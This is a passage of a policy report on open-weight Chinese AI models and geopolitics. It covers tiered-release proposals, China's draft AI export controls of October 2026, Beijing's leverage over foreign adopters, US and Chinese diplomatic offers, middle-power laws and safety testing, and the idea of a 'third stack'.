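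Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Beijing would be more likely to stop them if a model gave attackers a new advantage against Chinese systems, or if a model were proven able to help make a pathogen. Chinese officials may also think they have time, because American models are usually ahead and any unexpected danger should appear in the United States first.

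### Proposals for tiered release

Chinese scholars have proposed ways to keep most models open while holding some back. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of restriction at a May 2026 roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed.

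Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the last criterion might cover models that are already public, since many capable coding models can find such flaws. CNAS points out that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and they cannot recall a model whose release they wrongly allowed.

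Tiered release is not a specifically Chinese idea. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an academic proposal, also recommends making a model's openness depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. If Brazil or India adopted such a scheme, its form alone would not show that the idea came from Beijing.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The prohibited group would include both the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed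 AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the draft also covers the leading general-purpose models.

The exemptions matter more to most foreign users. A commerce ministry spokesman explained them to the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The table applies that explanation to the ways a model can reach another country.

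| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights or methods already public | Not covered |
| New open release of restricted technology | Licence, normally automatic |
| Restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
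| Restricted model installed on someone else's servers abroad | Licence |
| Prohibited technology | No export |

An Indonesian ministry could therefore keep using DeepSeek's app, or any weights DeepSeek has already published. But if it hired a Chinese company to install an unpublished model in a government data centre, the company might need a licence.

Under the draft, Beijing controls a restricted model mainly at release, because it loses control once the developer has a licence and publishes the weights. An automatic licence hardly slows a release, but it lets the state see what a company is about to publish and gives officials a procedure they could later tighten. The routes the draft leaves out give foreign users little extra protection from a cut-off, because a Chinese company can close an API account at any time.

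AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have already had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, while the ministries work on the final rules. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has not yet released. The founder of a Chinese AI startup told the same outlet that companies had previously held back from foreign business because they had to guess what was allowed. Clearer rules could therefore increase the supply of Chinese models abroad in the short run.

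The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have adopted a final version since the comment period closed.

### How much leverage Beijing would have

If Beijing stopped all open releases tomorrow, foreign users would keep the models they had downloaded but lose later improvements. The effect would depend on the alternatives. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the leading closed models than the best Chinese one was. With that gap, withholding the next Kimi would set most ministries back about three months, and they would also have to switch models. The threat would be more serious if American companies stopped publishing good open models.

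Ethiopia's solution of using both Alibaba and DeepSeek protects a customer against a price rise by either company, but not against a Chinese export ban, which would bind both. A country that wants protection from Beijing needs a second supplier outside China. Similarly, dividing chip orders between two American companies does not protect a country against American licensing decisions.

Using this leverage would also hurt Beijing. Chinese models appeal to foreign governments partly because nobody can take them away, and a ban would make future releases look less dependable. Sharma notes that both powers have now given customers reason to doubt them, Washington by announcing chip caps and then abandoning them, and Beijing by debating controls on weights.

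### What Chinese and American diplomacy offer

China's main new institution is the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI, and Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up a decade earlier to finance construction. The main benefit the new organisation offers is access to models, but non-members can download most of them too. Members may benefit further from the October draft, since the commerce ministry promised them more help with technology exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

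That promise gives China a plausible way to influence rules through membership rather than model use. A government might join because it wants Chinese investment or a voice in the negotiations, even if its engineers use Llama. No study seems to have tested whether heavy users of Chinese models joined more often, or later voted with China more often, than lighter users with similar trade and political ties. Researchers would need to show this to link model use to diplomatic positions.

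The United States offers hardware, cloud services and closed models. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that 78 companies have applied to the American AI Exports Program. Politico found that many large AI companies doubted that the program's federal support would do much for their foreign sales. Pax Silica, a separate American initiative on chip and critical mineral supplies, has 24 signatories.

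In June 2026 Washington damaged its own offer by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models, including Fable 5. It soon reversed the order. According to a Lawfare article, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of to chips. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Qwen.

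*Lawfare* treats these releases as replies to the American order. The order may explain their timing and advertising, but Rio's engineers had probably picked Qwen before it, since two days is very little time to choose a base model, adapt it and publish the result. The episode still supports the argument that American restrictions make governments want models they can keep. However, it involved access to a model, so it provides little evidence about the effect of chip limits.

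The Chinese and American offers can complement each other despite the rivalry. China gives away models but has few chips to sell, so countries that use its open weights must find and pay for the hardware themselves, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. The United States has the hardware but sells its best models as services it can withdraw. Several governments have combined China's Qwen models with American Nvidia chips. According to Sharma, African projects that aim for sovereignty often rely on American clouds and grants. Sharma argues that Washington would compete better by offering good open models and affordable computing power on terms that a government could defend at home.

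### Laws and tests made by middle powers

Many middle powers are writing their own rules. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, Japan passed a lighter one in 2025, and Vietnam's legislature approved one in December 2025. The Korean and Vietnamese laws resemble the European Union's AI Act in putting heavier duties on riskier uses. South Koreans barely use DeepSeek, and ChatGPT leads in Vietnam, so the popularity of Chinese models does not explain why either country legislated.

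Governments have also begun to test models together. Safety institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Kenya, belong to an international network that the United States helped found in 2024. In an exercise led by Singapore and Japan and published in 2025, members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large, in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili, Farsi and Korean. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The same method would work on Qwen or Kimi, and could also help fill the gap in tests of political censorship in such languages.

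Regional benchmarks could give countries that adopt foreign models influence over the developers. AI Singapore's SEA-HELM tests models in Southeast Asian languages, including on cultural knowledge and safety. If ministries required a minimum score before buying a model, Alibaba and Google would both have reason to meet a standard written in Singapore. The benchmark would have less influence if people only consulted its rankings.

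### The idea of a third stack

Some middle powers would like an alternative to both the United States and China as suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, describes a possible "third stack". A stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The third stack would combine open models with hardware from various sources. It would work only if a coalition of countries agreed on common standards for buying and using AI, so that they could bargain as one large customer.

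The coalition would have many existing projects to build on. The Center for a New American Security tracks 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, in the newsletter consensusdrift. But governments could be duplicating one another's work. Stanford FSI found that many such efforts lack clear funding and expertise, and that each country has reason to let others pay. Washington could also tempt members away with bilateral deals if it saw the coalition as a threat.

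A coalition could build or adapt its own models within a few years, but it would probably still depend on American chips or, if China ever has enough to export, Chinese ones. Abu Dhabi's K2-V2 is about as independent as a national model gets, and its developers still trained it on Nvidia chips. A third stack would give its members more choice of models and better terms for hardware, but not independence from both powers.

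Harithas similarly expected countries in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule to build their own middling AI technologies, good enough for most purposes, and to drift slowly out of American control without joining China. According to Stanford FSI, the value of this strategy depends on how many tasks need the best models. If a "good enough" model can run tax offices and hospitals, a country needs the leading American systems only for a few special purposes. It might bargain for access to those systems by offering something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

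### Fragmented norms or freedom to choose

Whoever holds a model's weights can change its rules by retraining it. People who value national choice and people who worry about fragmentation are largely describing this same fact. Indonesia, for example, can decide how a model should discuss religion, but if every country can retrain a model, developers and governments may stop sharing any expectation of what models should refuse.

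Whether this is a problem depends on the rule. If models in Jakarta and Manila describe the South China Sea differently, that does little harm to people elsewhere. Weak safeguards against cyberattacks, however, can harm people in countries that had no say in them. Middle powers can do little about this, since attackers can use the original weights whatever an adopter does to its own copy. Chinese and American companies and their governments make the important decision, which is whether to release the model at all.

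In September 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on such risks and a channel for reporting serious incidents involving advanced AI. Middle powers could ask to join those talks, but Stanford FSI found that their debates about sovereignty are mostly about dependence and access and rarely cover catastrophic risks. The institute thinks this could change if widely available models began to cause serious harm across borders.

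Adopters are also likely to change the models' answers only on subjects they care about. If many countries build on the same few Chinese base models, their versions could differ on local religion and politics, where governments pay attention, but still give similar answers on Chinese subjects, where nobody checks. Researchers could test this by asking a large sample of Qwen derivatives from different countries about both kinds of subject.
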